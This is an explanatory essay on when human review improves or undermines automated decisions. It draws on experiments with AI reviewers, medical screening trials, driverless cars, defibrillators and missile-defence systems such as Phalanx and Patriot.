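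| AI errors per 1,000 | Errors the reviewer fixes | Errors the reviewer adds | Errors after review | Highest w at which review still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 160 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | 45 | 105 | 4.4% |
| 50 | 20 | 47.5 | 77.5 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 49.5 | 55.5 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the reviewer raises the number of errors from 10 to more than 55. A real reviewer would probably notice that the software is seldom wrong and overrule it less often. That lowers both w and c, and if both fall by half, the break-even point doesn't change. To remain useful as the AI improves, the reviewer has to get better at telling its wrong decisions from its right ones, even though there are fewer wrong ones to learn from and those that remain may be harder to spot.

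A missed bleed is worse than a wasted journey, but the calculation so far counts them equally. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a bleed. The software misses 20 of these and recalls 80 healthy patients, which makes 100 errors. At the same rates as before, the reviewer catches 8 of the missed bleeds and cancels 32 of the needless recalls. The reviewer also cancels the recalls of 4 patients who do have a bleed, and recalls 41 healthy patients the software had cleared.

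Total errors still rise by five, but the hospital now misses 16 bleeds instead of 20. If we count a needless recall as one unit of harm and a missed bleed as 20, the reviewer has prevented 192 units and caused 121. Leaving aside the radiologist's time, review is worthwhile here if a missed bleed is more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless recall.

The hospital could do better still by letting the reviewer add recalls but not cancel them. The reviewer would then catch the 8 missed bleeds and add 41 needless recalls, for a net benefit of 119 units instead of 71. The benefit of review therefore depends on which decisions the reviewer may overturn, as well as on how good the reviewer is. Letting a reviewer overturn decisions in only one direction makes sense when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

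### Experiments with newer models

Two experiments from 2026 provide real figures for this calculation. The earlier one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), put 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The questions tested expert knowledge, fact-checking, reading long texts and detecting deception. On the 952 questions set aside for the main test, the people got 49.9% right by majority vote and the AI got 68.9%. A rule that chose between their answers based on how confident each was got 69.3%.

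That gain of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance, and the study was far too small to detect an effect of that size. There was little room for improvement anyway, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with questions the AI was uncertain about. Participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. But accuracy rose 17.4 points on questions the AI had got right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. People improved mostly by adopting the AI's correct answers, with little sign that they got better at catching its mistakes.

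In the later experiment, people and the AI were more evenly matched. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Many items involved checking an AI's behaviour, for example whether it had lied or whether its plan was dangerous. The majority vote of three people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers had left out tasks on which models scored 70% or more.

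People and Sonnet often made mistakes on different items. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true for 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78%. Always using the human answer would correct 127 of Sonnet's errors per 1,000 items but replace 155 of its correct answers with wrong ones, a net loss, as in the hospital example.

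Here too, assistance changed which errors people caught. In one version, they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but the share of Sonnet's errors on which they gave the right answer fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Per 1,000 items, people with this help corrected about 71 of Sonnet's errors and replaced about 107 of its correct answers with wrong ones. When detailed plans by AI agents were unsafe, people judged 89.7% of them correctly without help and 81.2% with it.

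Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused these changes. They also tested automatic ways of choosing between the human's answer and the AI's, in 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. On average, even the best method for each combination scored 0.3 points below whichever source was better alone. The difference between 65% and 78% is real, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to capture it.

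Neither experiment tested professionals. A radiologist knows far more about scans than someone recruited online knows about graduate-level chemistry, and might catch many more errors. The results are more worrying when a generalist signs off on a specialised system's work.

### Why reviewers misjudge good and bad advice

Automation bias explains some of the missed errors. It can lead a radiologist to approve a recall without opening the scan, or to overlook a bleed because the software didn't highlight it. This reliance is understandable, because when software is right 99 times in 100, checking its work rarely turns up a mistake, and busy people learn to stop checking.

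Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who distrust a system or overestimate their own abilities override accurate and fair outputs. This makes automation bias harder to cure, because a hospital that warns its radiologists to trust the software less may find that they correct more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. General suspicion raises both c and w. The warning helps only if it makes radiologists more suspicious of the cases the software gets wrong.

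People who consider the AI's advice carefully can make a different mistake. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who forgets that they and the AI are looking at the same evidence. For example, a doctor sees a faint shadow on a scan and is mildly worried. The software flags the patient because of the same shadow. The doctor treats the flag as independent evidence and becomes much more worried than the shadow warrants.

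In this model, the effect of advice depends on how much of the software's information the doctor already has. If there is little overlap, even a doctor who makes this mistake gains from the advice. With more overlap, weak software makes the doctor worse, and the hospital should withhold it until it improves. If the overlap is very high, assistance is never best, so the hospital should rely on the doctor alone while the software is weak and on the software alone once it is strong. Whatever the overlap, the software alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and doctors don't get better at using it. These results come from a simplified mathematical model, but Amin and colleagues also cite field evidence that AI predictions sometimes made radiologists' diagnoses worse.

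Some shared errors may not come from deference. Shi and colleagues showed people several candidate answers without revealing which one Sonnet preferred. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about whether an AI was lying, 11% of those who picked a listed answer in these cases chose the right one. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they can't have been following it. Perhaps the wrong answer Sonnet preferred also looked more plausible to them.

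### Doctors and judges

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose written cases with or without OpenAI's GPT-4. Doctors with access to it scored a median of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, but the doctors used it however they liked, so inexperience with the tool may explain some of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the doctors who used it.

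A later trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had better results. In it, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, such as which tests or treatments to order. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on the model's score.

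GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer systems have done much better on written cases, but the comparisons tend to overstate their advantage over doctors. Margondai and colleagues discuss a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published cases, where 21 doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were generalists who could not search the internet or consult a colleague, the cases were unusually hard, and researchers connected with Microsoft ran the test. The result suggests that a doctor who reviews such a system could face the problem in the last row of the override table, but it doesn't show that a hospital could do without doctors.

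In many American courts, software estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial, and the judge may depart from its recommendation. It is hard to tell whether judges make better decisions when they do, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

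They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and to overreact less to striking events.

An average for all judges would hide this. A court could in principle let only judges with a good record override the algorithm, but it would first have to keep such records, and few judges would welcome the policy. The study also scores judges only on what defendants did after release. A judge who frees a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them may be accepting a higher risk for a good reason. An algorithm's forecast doesn't measure how much risk is worth accepting, so overriding it in her case isn't necessarily a mistake.

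Every experiment described here relies on an answer key, which limits what we can learn from them about human review. When people disagree about values rather than facts, there may be no key, and accuracy is the wrong test of what a reviewer contributes. But people who defend review for this reason give up the claim that the reviewer is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Does requiring human oversight legitimise bad systems?

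The policy scholar Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms. As Sterz and colleagues summarise his critique, lawmakers want a person involved because they don't trust the system to act alone, but there is little evidence that people can do the job the law gives them. The requirement can even make matters worse, because a government agency that couldn't defend using a flawed algorithm on its own can point to the official who checks it, even though that official rarely catches anything. Organisations also often buy such systems to overcome the weaknesses of human judgement, but then rely on the same people to supervise the results.

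Green would reverse the burden of proof. An institution would have to show that people can oversee a system effectively before relying on their oversight to justify using it. This would be a demanding requirement, because none of the evidence so far suggests that an institution can assume such oversight is effective.

Defenders of human oversight reply that badly designed review is no argument against review itself. Sterz and colleagues make this argument and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. They argue that an overseer needs control over their own actions and the intention to reduce risk, as well as information and authority. A hospital can work on all of these, for instance by shortening shifts so that people stay alert and making sure that nobody is penalized for slowing down the queue.

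Training and confidence scores have helped people review an AI's decisions in some studies but not in others. Sterz and colleagues describe software that narrows a person's choice to a short list, built to contain the right answer with a chosen probability. On some tasks, people did better when they had to choose from the list. Shi and colleagues mention a fact-checking study in which people relied on an AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking for the person's own judgement before showing the AI's, though they haven't tested this on their tasks.

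If the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues is right, feedback may be the most promising remedy, but important decisions often provide little of it. A judge who detains someone never learns how that person would have behaved if released. A radiologist who clears a patient may not hear that the patient later collapsed and went to another hospital. People who review targets in wartime get even less reliable feedback and work under far more pressure.

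Institutions can partly make up for this by planting cases with known answers. Airports already project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could mix old scans with known outcomes into its radiologists' work, show the software's recommendation for each, and tell the radiologists afterwards how they did. The hospital would learn how often each radiologist overrides the software correctly and incorrectly, which is roughly the evidence Green wants institutions to produce. The radiologists would also get the practice that participants in most experiments never had. The hospital would probably find that some radiologists make the software's decisions worse, and would then have to decide whether to train them, restrict what they may overturn, or stop asking them to review the software.

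## When does human supervision remove the benefit of automating?

Human supervision could make an automated system pointless even if the reviewer never overturned a correct decision. Reviewing takes time, labour and attention, and it requires a connection to the machine. If the system was automated to avoid one of these requirements, supervising every decision brings it back. This can happen when decisions come too fast for a person, when there are too many of them, when the benefit is that nobody has to watch, or when the machine is out of reach.

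Supervision does not remove other benefits. If software is valuable because it detects things that people miss, it can report them to a person, who then decides.

### Decisions too fast for a person

To supervise a decision, a person has to notice that something is happening, understand it and act. If these steps together take longer than the time available, even a very skilled person can't supervise the decision.

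An implanted defibrillator detects rhythms in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and gives a shock to restore a normal beat. The patient passes out within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth with every minute without a shock. The device usually acts in well under a minute. If it instead sent the heart trace to a cardiologist and waited for approval, even a quick reply, within two minutes, would reduce the patient's chance of survival by about a fifth, and the patient could die if the cardiologist missed the call.

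In the MADIT II trial, published in 2002, doctors gave defibrillators to some of 1,232 patients whose hearts had been weakened by a heart attack. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the patients with a defibrillator died, compared with 19.8% of those without one. Most of the reduction in deaths depends on the device delivering a shock without a person's approval.

A similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), pulls an F-16 fighter up when it is about to hit the ground. A tight turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's brain to make the pilot pass out, and the jet may crash before the pilot wakes. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, pilots flying working aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths, and the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% figure is a developer's estimate, but Lockheed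 Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 actual saves, involving 13 pilots. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada about six months apart and would almost certainly have died without the software.

If the system needed the pilot's approval, it would fail in exactly these cases. Approval would also be a poor safeguard when the pilot is awake. Lockheed Martin lists disorientation and fixation on a target among the dangers, and a pilot who wrongly believes the jet is climbing may well refuse to let the software pull it up.

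Defence Blog notes that the pilot can still override the system, so the pilot stays on the loop unless they lose consciousness, which takes them out of it. Air Combat Command, which equips the US Air Force's fighter units, gives a design rule that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. The software therefore leaves the pilot in charge as long as they could still avoid the ground.

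The conflict comes from how much time there is to decide, so it arises even if neither device is AI in the modern sense, and it would be the same for a more sophisticated machine.

### More decisions than people can review

Sometimes a person has enough time for any one decision but not for all of them. The number of reviewers needed is the number of decisions per day, times the minutes per decision, divided by the minutes each reviewer works. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take about 333 hours, which would occupy about 42 people for eight hours each without a break. To cover weekends as well, the institution needs 59 people working five-day weeks, not counting cover for holidays. If half the decisions arrive within two hours and can't wait, it needs 84 people during those two hours.

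A large bank could afford 42 people to review its 10,000 mortgage decisions a day. A system that makes a million decisions a day would need more than 4,000 reviewers, and its owner would be tempted to shorten the reviews instead. At ten seconds per case, four people could get through the bank's 10,000 decisions, but they could not supervise them comprehensively.

The benefit of automating also depends on how long review takes compared with doing the work by hand. If a loan officer needs 40 minutes to assess an application and two minutes to check the software's assessment, the bank still saves 95% of the officer's time. But a radiologist can check that a scan is normal only by reading it, so having software assess it first saves no time.

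Breast screening shows how much an institution can gain by reducing this work. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists displayed only after looking at the scan themselves.

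The final results add interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
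| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost no change in false alarms. The paper also presents the lower rate of interval cancers as a benefit, but that difference could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the upper end of the interval was just below that limit.

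The hospitals saved work by having radiologists do fewer readings. If they had required two radiologists for every scan, they would have lost that saving but could probably have kept much of the improvement in detection. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support. The radiologists found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group read without AI, but did no less work.

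MASAI doesn't show that hospitals can do without radiologists, since at least one radiologist read every scan. The radiologists also rejected many of the software's warnings. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The software did replace people in one respect, though, by deciding which women would get a second reading.

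According to AJMC, lead author Jessie Gommers thinks the final results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists. Britain is now testing a similar change on nearly 700,000 women. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* says that most scans may need only one specialist instead of two, and that a specialist will still see every scan.

### Benefits that come from not having to watch

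A driverless taxi is useful partly because its passenger can read, sleep or be drunk. If passengers had to watch the road and be ready to brake, they couldn't do any of these things, and a blind person couldn't travel alone. The company could pay someone to sit in the driver's seat and watch the road instead, but then it would be paying for a driver again.

Having a person only watch the system isn't reliably safe either, because people's attention drifts when nothing happens. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking at a phone.

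Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has removed the person in the driver's seat. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The exact figure is uncertain because these crashes are rare, and the company has an interest in the result. The mileage is also too small to compare deaths usefully. American drivers have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles, so at that rate fewer than one would be expected over the distance Waymo covered.

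Waymo employs people who help its cars remotely. If a car can't tell which lane a set of traffic cones has closed, for example, it can send staff its camera images and a question. They can answer or suggest a route, but according to Waymo, the car's software keeps driving and can reject the suggestion. The staff don't watch every journey, and nobody approves the thousands of decisions to brake, turn or give way.

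So the remote staff help with some difficult cases, and the software handles the rest, including deciding when to request help. They offer no protection when the software makes a mistake with high confidence and doesn't request help. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

The same month, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but cars sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that staff replied late, and the stopped taxis added to the congestion. A small remote team had been enough on ordinary days because the cars rarely needed help at the same time.

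### Machines nobody can reach

When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a radio signal took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, but the descent took only about seven. By the time controllers learned that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, it was already on the ground, and any command would have taken another 11 minutes to arrive. So the spacecraft had to choose a safe landing spot itself by comparing its camera images with a stored map.

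Robot submarines are also hard to supervise remotely, because radio waves don't travel far through seawater and sound carries little information over long distances. In 2005 the British submarine Autosub2 failed to return from a mission under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. Its engineers couldn't see what had gone wrong or send a command to correct it.

When a machine is out of contact, people can supervise its every decision only if it waits for contact to return before acting. An uncrewed submarine surveying open water may be able to surface and wait for instructions, but one under an ice shelf can't surface, and a lander falling towards Mars can't pause its descent until instructions arrive.

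### Which conflicts belong to the task

An institution that says it can't supervise its software may mean only that supervision would be expensive. A useful test is whether the conflict between supervising the software and benefiting from it would remain if the institution hired more people, worked more slowly or bought better tools.

| Conflict | What might remove it | Where it remains |
|---|---|---|
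| Time | Earlier warning, or a longer delay before the machine acts | The illness or the approaching ground sets the deadline |
| Volume | More reviewers, or tools that make checking quicker | Checking takes as long as doing the work |
| Attention | Someone else does the watching | The benefit depends on nobody having to watch |
| Contact | A cable, a relay, or waiting for instructions | No signal can arrive in time, and the machine can't wait |

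Institutions create many of their own deadlines. A lender that promises a decision in ten seconds can't have a loan officer judge each application, but most applicants would lose little by waiting until the next day. The lender chose speed because customers like it, which may be a good business reason but is a much weaker reason to give up supervision than an emergency such as cardiac arrest.

Volume conflicts are usually about money, but more money can't always resolve them quickly. Lund University points out that breast radiologists are in short supply, so a hospital that wants a second reader may have nobody to hire. The shortage can justify using AI now but not permanently, since the country could train more radiologists.

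Whether the attention that supervision requires defeats the purpose of automating depends on who is meant to benefit. If every taxi had a remote driver, passengers would not have to drive, but the company would still have to pay a driver for each taxi. That defeats the purpose if the aim is cheap transport, but it could still work if the main aim is to let blind people travel alone, assuming the connection is good enough to drive safely.

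Even when the nature of a task makes human supervision conflict with the benefit of automating it, the conflict may affect only some of the task's decisions. A cardiologist can take weeks to decide whether a patient should get an implanted defibrillator, even though nobody could approve each shock in time.

### When giving up supervision is justified

Even when supervision conflicts with the benefit of automating, removing it is justified only if that benefit outweighs the harm from errors that nobody will catch. A driverless car that crashed twice as often as human drivers would free its passenger as completely as a safe one, but no sensible regulator would allow it on the road.

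Refusing to automate can do harm too. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) respond to the proposal that machines should not act alone where people disagree about the right thing to do. They argue that deciding not to act is itself a moral choice, and that keeping autonomous cars off the road would give up the chance to prevent many accidents.

The model by Amin and colleagues compares people and AI only by the average cost of their mistakes, leaving out delay and reviewers' wages. With these added, the condition is that an institution should give up supervision only if what supervision would use up is worth more than the harm it would prevent, after subtracting the harm that supervisors would cause by overturning correct decisions. In symbols:

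B > n × [e × c × h − (1 − e) × w × k]

B is the value of the benefit that supervision would remove, and n is the number of decisions. As in the override arithmetic, e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its wrong decisions that a reviewer would overturn, and w is the share of its correct decisions that a reviewer would overturn. An error the reviewer would have corrected causes average harm h, and an error the reviewer would have added causes average harm k.

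*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines 114,229 mammograms that radiologists had already read, to see what would have happened if software had cleared the lowest-risk ones without a radiologist. With one cut-off, the software would have cleared 85,220 scans, or 75%. Of these, 223 belonged to women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Radiologists had caught 141 of these cancers and missed 82. They had also recalled 5,803 women without cancer whose scans the software would have cleared.

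For this cut-off, the condition becomes B > 141h − 5,803k, where h is the harm of a missed cancer and k is the harm of a needless recall. If a missed cancer is less than about 41 times as bad as a needless recall, the right-hand side is negative, so clearing the scans is worthwhile even if saving radiologists' time has no value. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad, the right-hand side is 8,297k, so each of the 85,220 readings saved must be worth more than about a tenth of the harm of a needless recall.

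A more cautious cut-off would have cleared 41,127 scans, or 36%, and missed 30 cancers that the radiologists had caught. Clearing the next 44,093 scans meant missing another 111. A hospital could reasonably choose the more cautious cut-off and have radiologists read those 44,093 scans.

Radiologists might also miss fewer cancers if they had fewer scans to read. Bernstein and colleagues calculate that if radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they used to miss in the remaining scans, the cautious cut-off would not increase missed cancers overall. The 30% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the true figure. If radiologists caught only 10%, the hospital would still miss about 17 more cancers than before.

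A Spanish trial offers more direct evidence. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) compared two ways of reading the scans of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software cleared low-risk scans alone, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second method reduced the radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. It also recalled 14.8% more women, an increase above the limit the researchers had set. Every woman's scans also had the standard reading, so the trial could measure the effects of leaving low-risk scans to software without denying any woman that reading.

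If supervision would always come too late, the comparison is with having no machine. For a defibrillator, B is then the value of the lives it saves, and the right-hand side is the total harm of its wrong shocks, n × e × h. Wrong shocks are painful and may be dangerous. In the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, doctors programmed some patients' devices to treat heart rates only from 200 beats a minute, and others to treat them from 170. The higher threshold cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79% and the risk of death by 55%. Nobody could have supervised the shocks in either group, but that didn't justify using the lower threshold.

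The condition adds up benefits and harms regardless of who gets them. A taxi passenger gains an hour to read, while pedestrians bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. A court also can't treat a defendant's claim to address a judge before sentencing as a harm to weigh against saved hours. Meeting the condition is therefore necessary for giving up supervision but may not be sufficient.

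An institution can also be wrong about e, since software that works well in one place may do worse in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography software on past scans and then ran it at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, without letting it affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the software's threshold. If nobody reads the scans the software clears, a hospital may discover such a problem only when women return with cancer.

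Vara, a Berlin company, announced in September 2026 that it had European certification for software that can report mammograms as normal without a radiologist, which it says is a first for breast screening. A separate system monitors changes in equipment and daily performance, and switches a site back to having radiologists read every scan if either moves outside set limits. This fallback protects patients only if the site still has enough radiologists to take over and they have stayed in practice at reading the scans the software had been clearing.

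## Why do missile defences fire without waiting for approval?

A ship's crew can't extend the time it has to stop an incoming missile, just as a doctor can't extend the time to treat a cardiac arrest. For decades, armed forces have therefore let machines fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Aegis system on warships and the US Army's Patriot batteries among the weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and attack targets without a person triggering each shot. These weapons are the best-known support for the claim that machines may sometimes replace people in important decisions, but Patriot batteries have also killed allied aircrew.

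### From detection to firing

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980. It is meant to stop missiles and aircraft that have got past every other defence. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), no other deployed gun of this type carries out every step by itself.

One radar searches the sky around the ship. When it detects an object, the computer calculates the object's speed and course and compares them with preset limits, such as a minimum speed and a maximum distance at which the object would pass the ship. If the object falls within the limits, a second radar tracks it, and the gun turns towards it and fires at 4,500 rounds a minute. The radar follows both the target and the bullets, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. Once the computer classifies the target as destroyed, the gun stops and the search resumes.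 The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 20 seconds of firing.

The crew can run Phalanx in manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the computer does everything up to firing and displays a recommendation, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the computer fires without waiting. Switching modes changes whether the computer assists the operator or replaces them in the decision to fire, but the radar, limits and calculations stay the same. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, says the newer Block 1B version has control stations where operators can identify targets by sight before the gun engages them. This is most useful against boats and helicopters, which are slow enough for operators to check.

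Aegis covers a much larger area and controls several kinds of weapon. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes four modes in *Army of None* (2018). In manual mode, the crew carries out most steps of an engagement. In semi-automatic mode, the computer works out how to hit a target, and a person decides whether to fire. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the ship fires. In Auto-Special, the ship fires at anything that meets the crew's criteria unless someone stops it.

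The crew enters the criteria for automatic fire beforehand and can adjust them to the surroundings. In busy waters, for instance, a captain might allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects coming from one direction. The captain then decides which class of targets the ship may fire at, but nobody decides whether to fire at each particular object.

### How long a person has

A missile flying just above the waves stays below the horizon until it is roughly 20 km from the ship. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, it covers that distance in about 67 seconds. At 680 metres per second, twice the speed of sound, it takes about 29 seconds.

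The crew can't use all of this time. The radar and computer need a few seconds to establish that the object is real and where it is going. The gun also has to open fire while the missile is still some way off, because the wreckage of a missile destroyed at the last moment can hit the ship anyway. If the radar detects the missile at distance D, the missile flies at speed v, tracking takes t seconds and the gun must open fire by distance R, the time left for a person is

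(D − R)/v − t

The Navy's fact sheet doesn't give t or R for Phalanx. Suppose tracking takes five seconds and the gun must open fire when the missile is 2 km away.

| First detected at | Speed | Hits the ship after | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 seconds | 55 seconds |
| 20 km | 680 m/s | 29 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 10 km | 680 m/s | 15 seconds | 7 seconds |
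| 5 km | 300 m/s | 17 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 5 km | 680 m/s | 7 seconds | None |

The ship may be late to detect a small missile, or one that approaches from behind a coastline. Interceptor missiles, which the ship would use before the gun, need an even earlier decision because they take time to reach the target.

Even someone paying full attention needs about half a second to see a problem and act on it, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article by a former Navy fighter pilot who became a robotics professor. Most rows of the table allow enough time for that, so reaction time alone doesn't rule out human approval. An operator already watching the screen could press a button within 21 seconds.

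In 21 seconds, the operator could hardly learn anything that isn't already in the computer's data. The symbol on the screen comes from the same radar data that the computer used, and calling another ship or checking a flight schedule would take longer than the missile takes to arrive. An operator who approved the shot would therefore mostly be trusting the symbol, and the ship would lose several seconds waiting for the approval.

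If four of the faster missiles appear at 20 km at once, the operator has only about five seconds for each. The psychologist John Hawley worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and became a critic of how the US Army automated it. But in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) accepts that a defence against many ballistic missiles at once has to run almost by itself. He thinks operators who distrust the machine and hold it back too much could be overwhelmed.

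Other missiles leave more time. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for the Al Hussein. A battery detects the missile only partway through its flight, but the crew might still have time to ask headquarters what else is in the air.

### Why the example is hard to dismiss

The counterexample works only if the decision window is short and the machine may permissibly fire without anyone judging the shot. The second condition is unusually easy to accept in missile defence.

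Nobody is on board a missile, so shooting one down kills no one directly, though falling debris might. The gun stays on its ship and reaches a few kilometres. It fires based on speed and course, which radar can measure, so it doesn't need to detect whether someone means harm. The crew chooses when to turn on automatic fire and can turn it off. Scharre points out in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre* that people supervising Patriot or Aegis can take back control immediately after an accident, which they could not do with a robot sent to hunt for targets.

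Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, and it never fired. The missiles killed 37 sailors. Automatic fire might not have saved them, since the gun could have missed.

Even opponents of autonomous weapons tend to treat these defences differently. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that early systems against incoming projectiles raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. US policy also exempts some defensive systems from the extra review it requires for other autonomous weapons.

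The most promising way to let a person decide while protecting the ship just as well is to detect the missile earlier. On the assumptions above, giving that person two minutes to check a missile flying at 680 metres per second would require detecting it 87 km away. A radar aircraft flying high above the fleet can sometimes do that, but a ship on its own can't, because the curve of the Earth hides the missile. Human approval could therefore work for a well-equipped fleet in good conditions, but not for every ship that might come under attack.

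These systems fire at whatever the computer classifies as a missile, and the classification can be wrong, which is a harder problem for the example.

### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down

Patriot batteries launch guided missiles from trucks. The US Army introduced them in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft and later adapted them to intercept ballistic missiles. A battery in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among ordinary air traffic, where it is far easier to misidentify a target.

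During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that nine were against ballistic missiles and two were against allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the nine ballistic missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

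The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the battery's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't answer, probably because its equipment had lost power without the crew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

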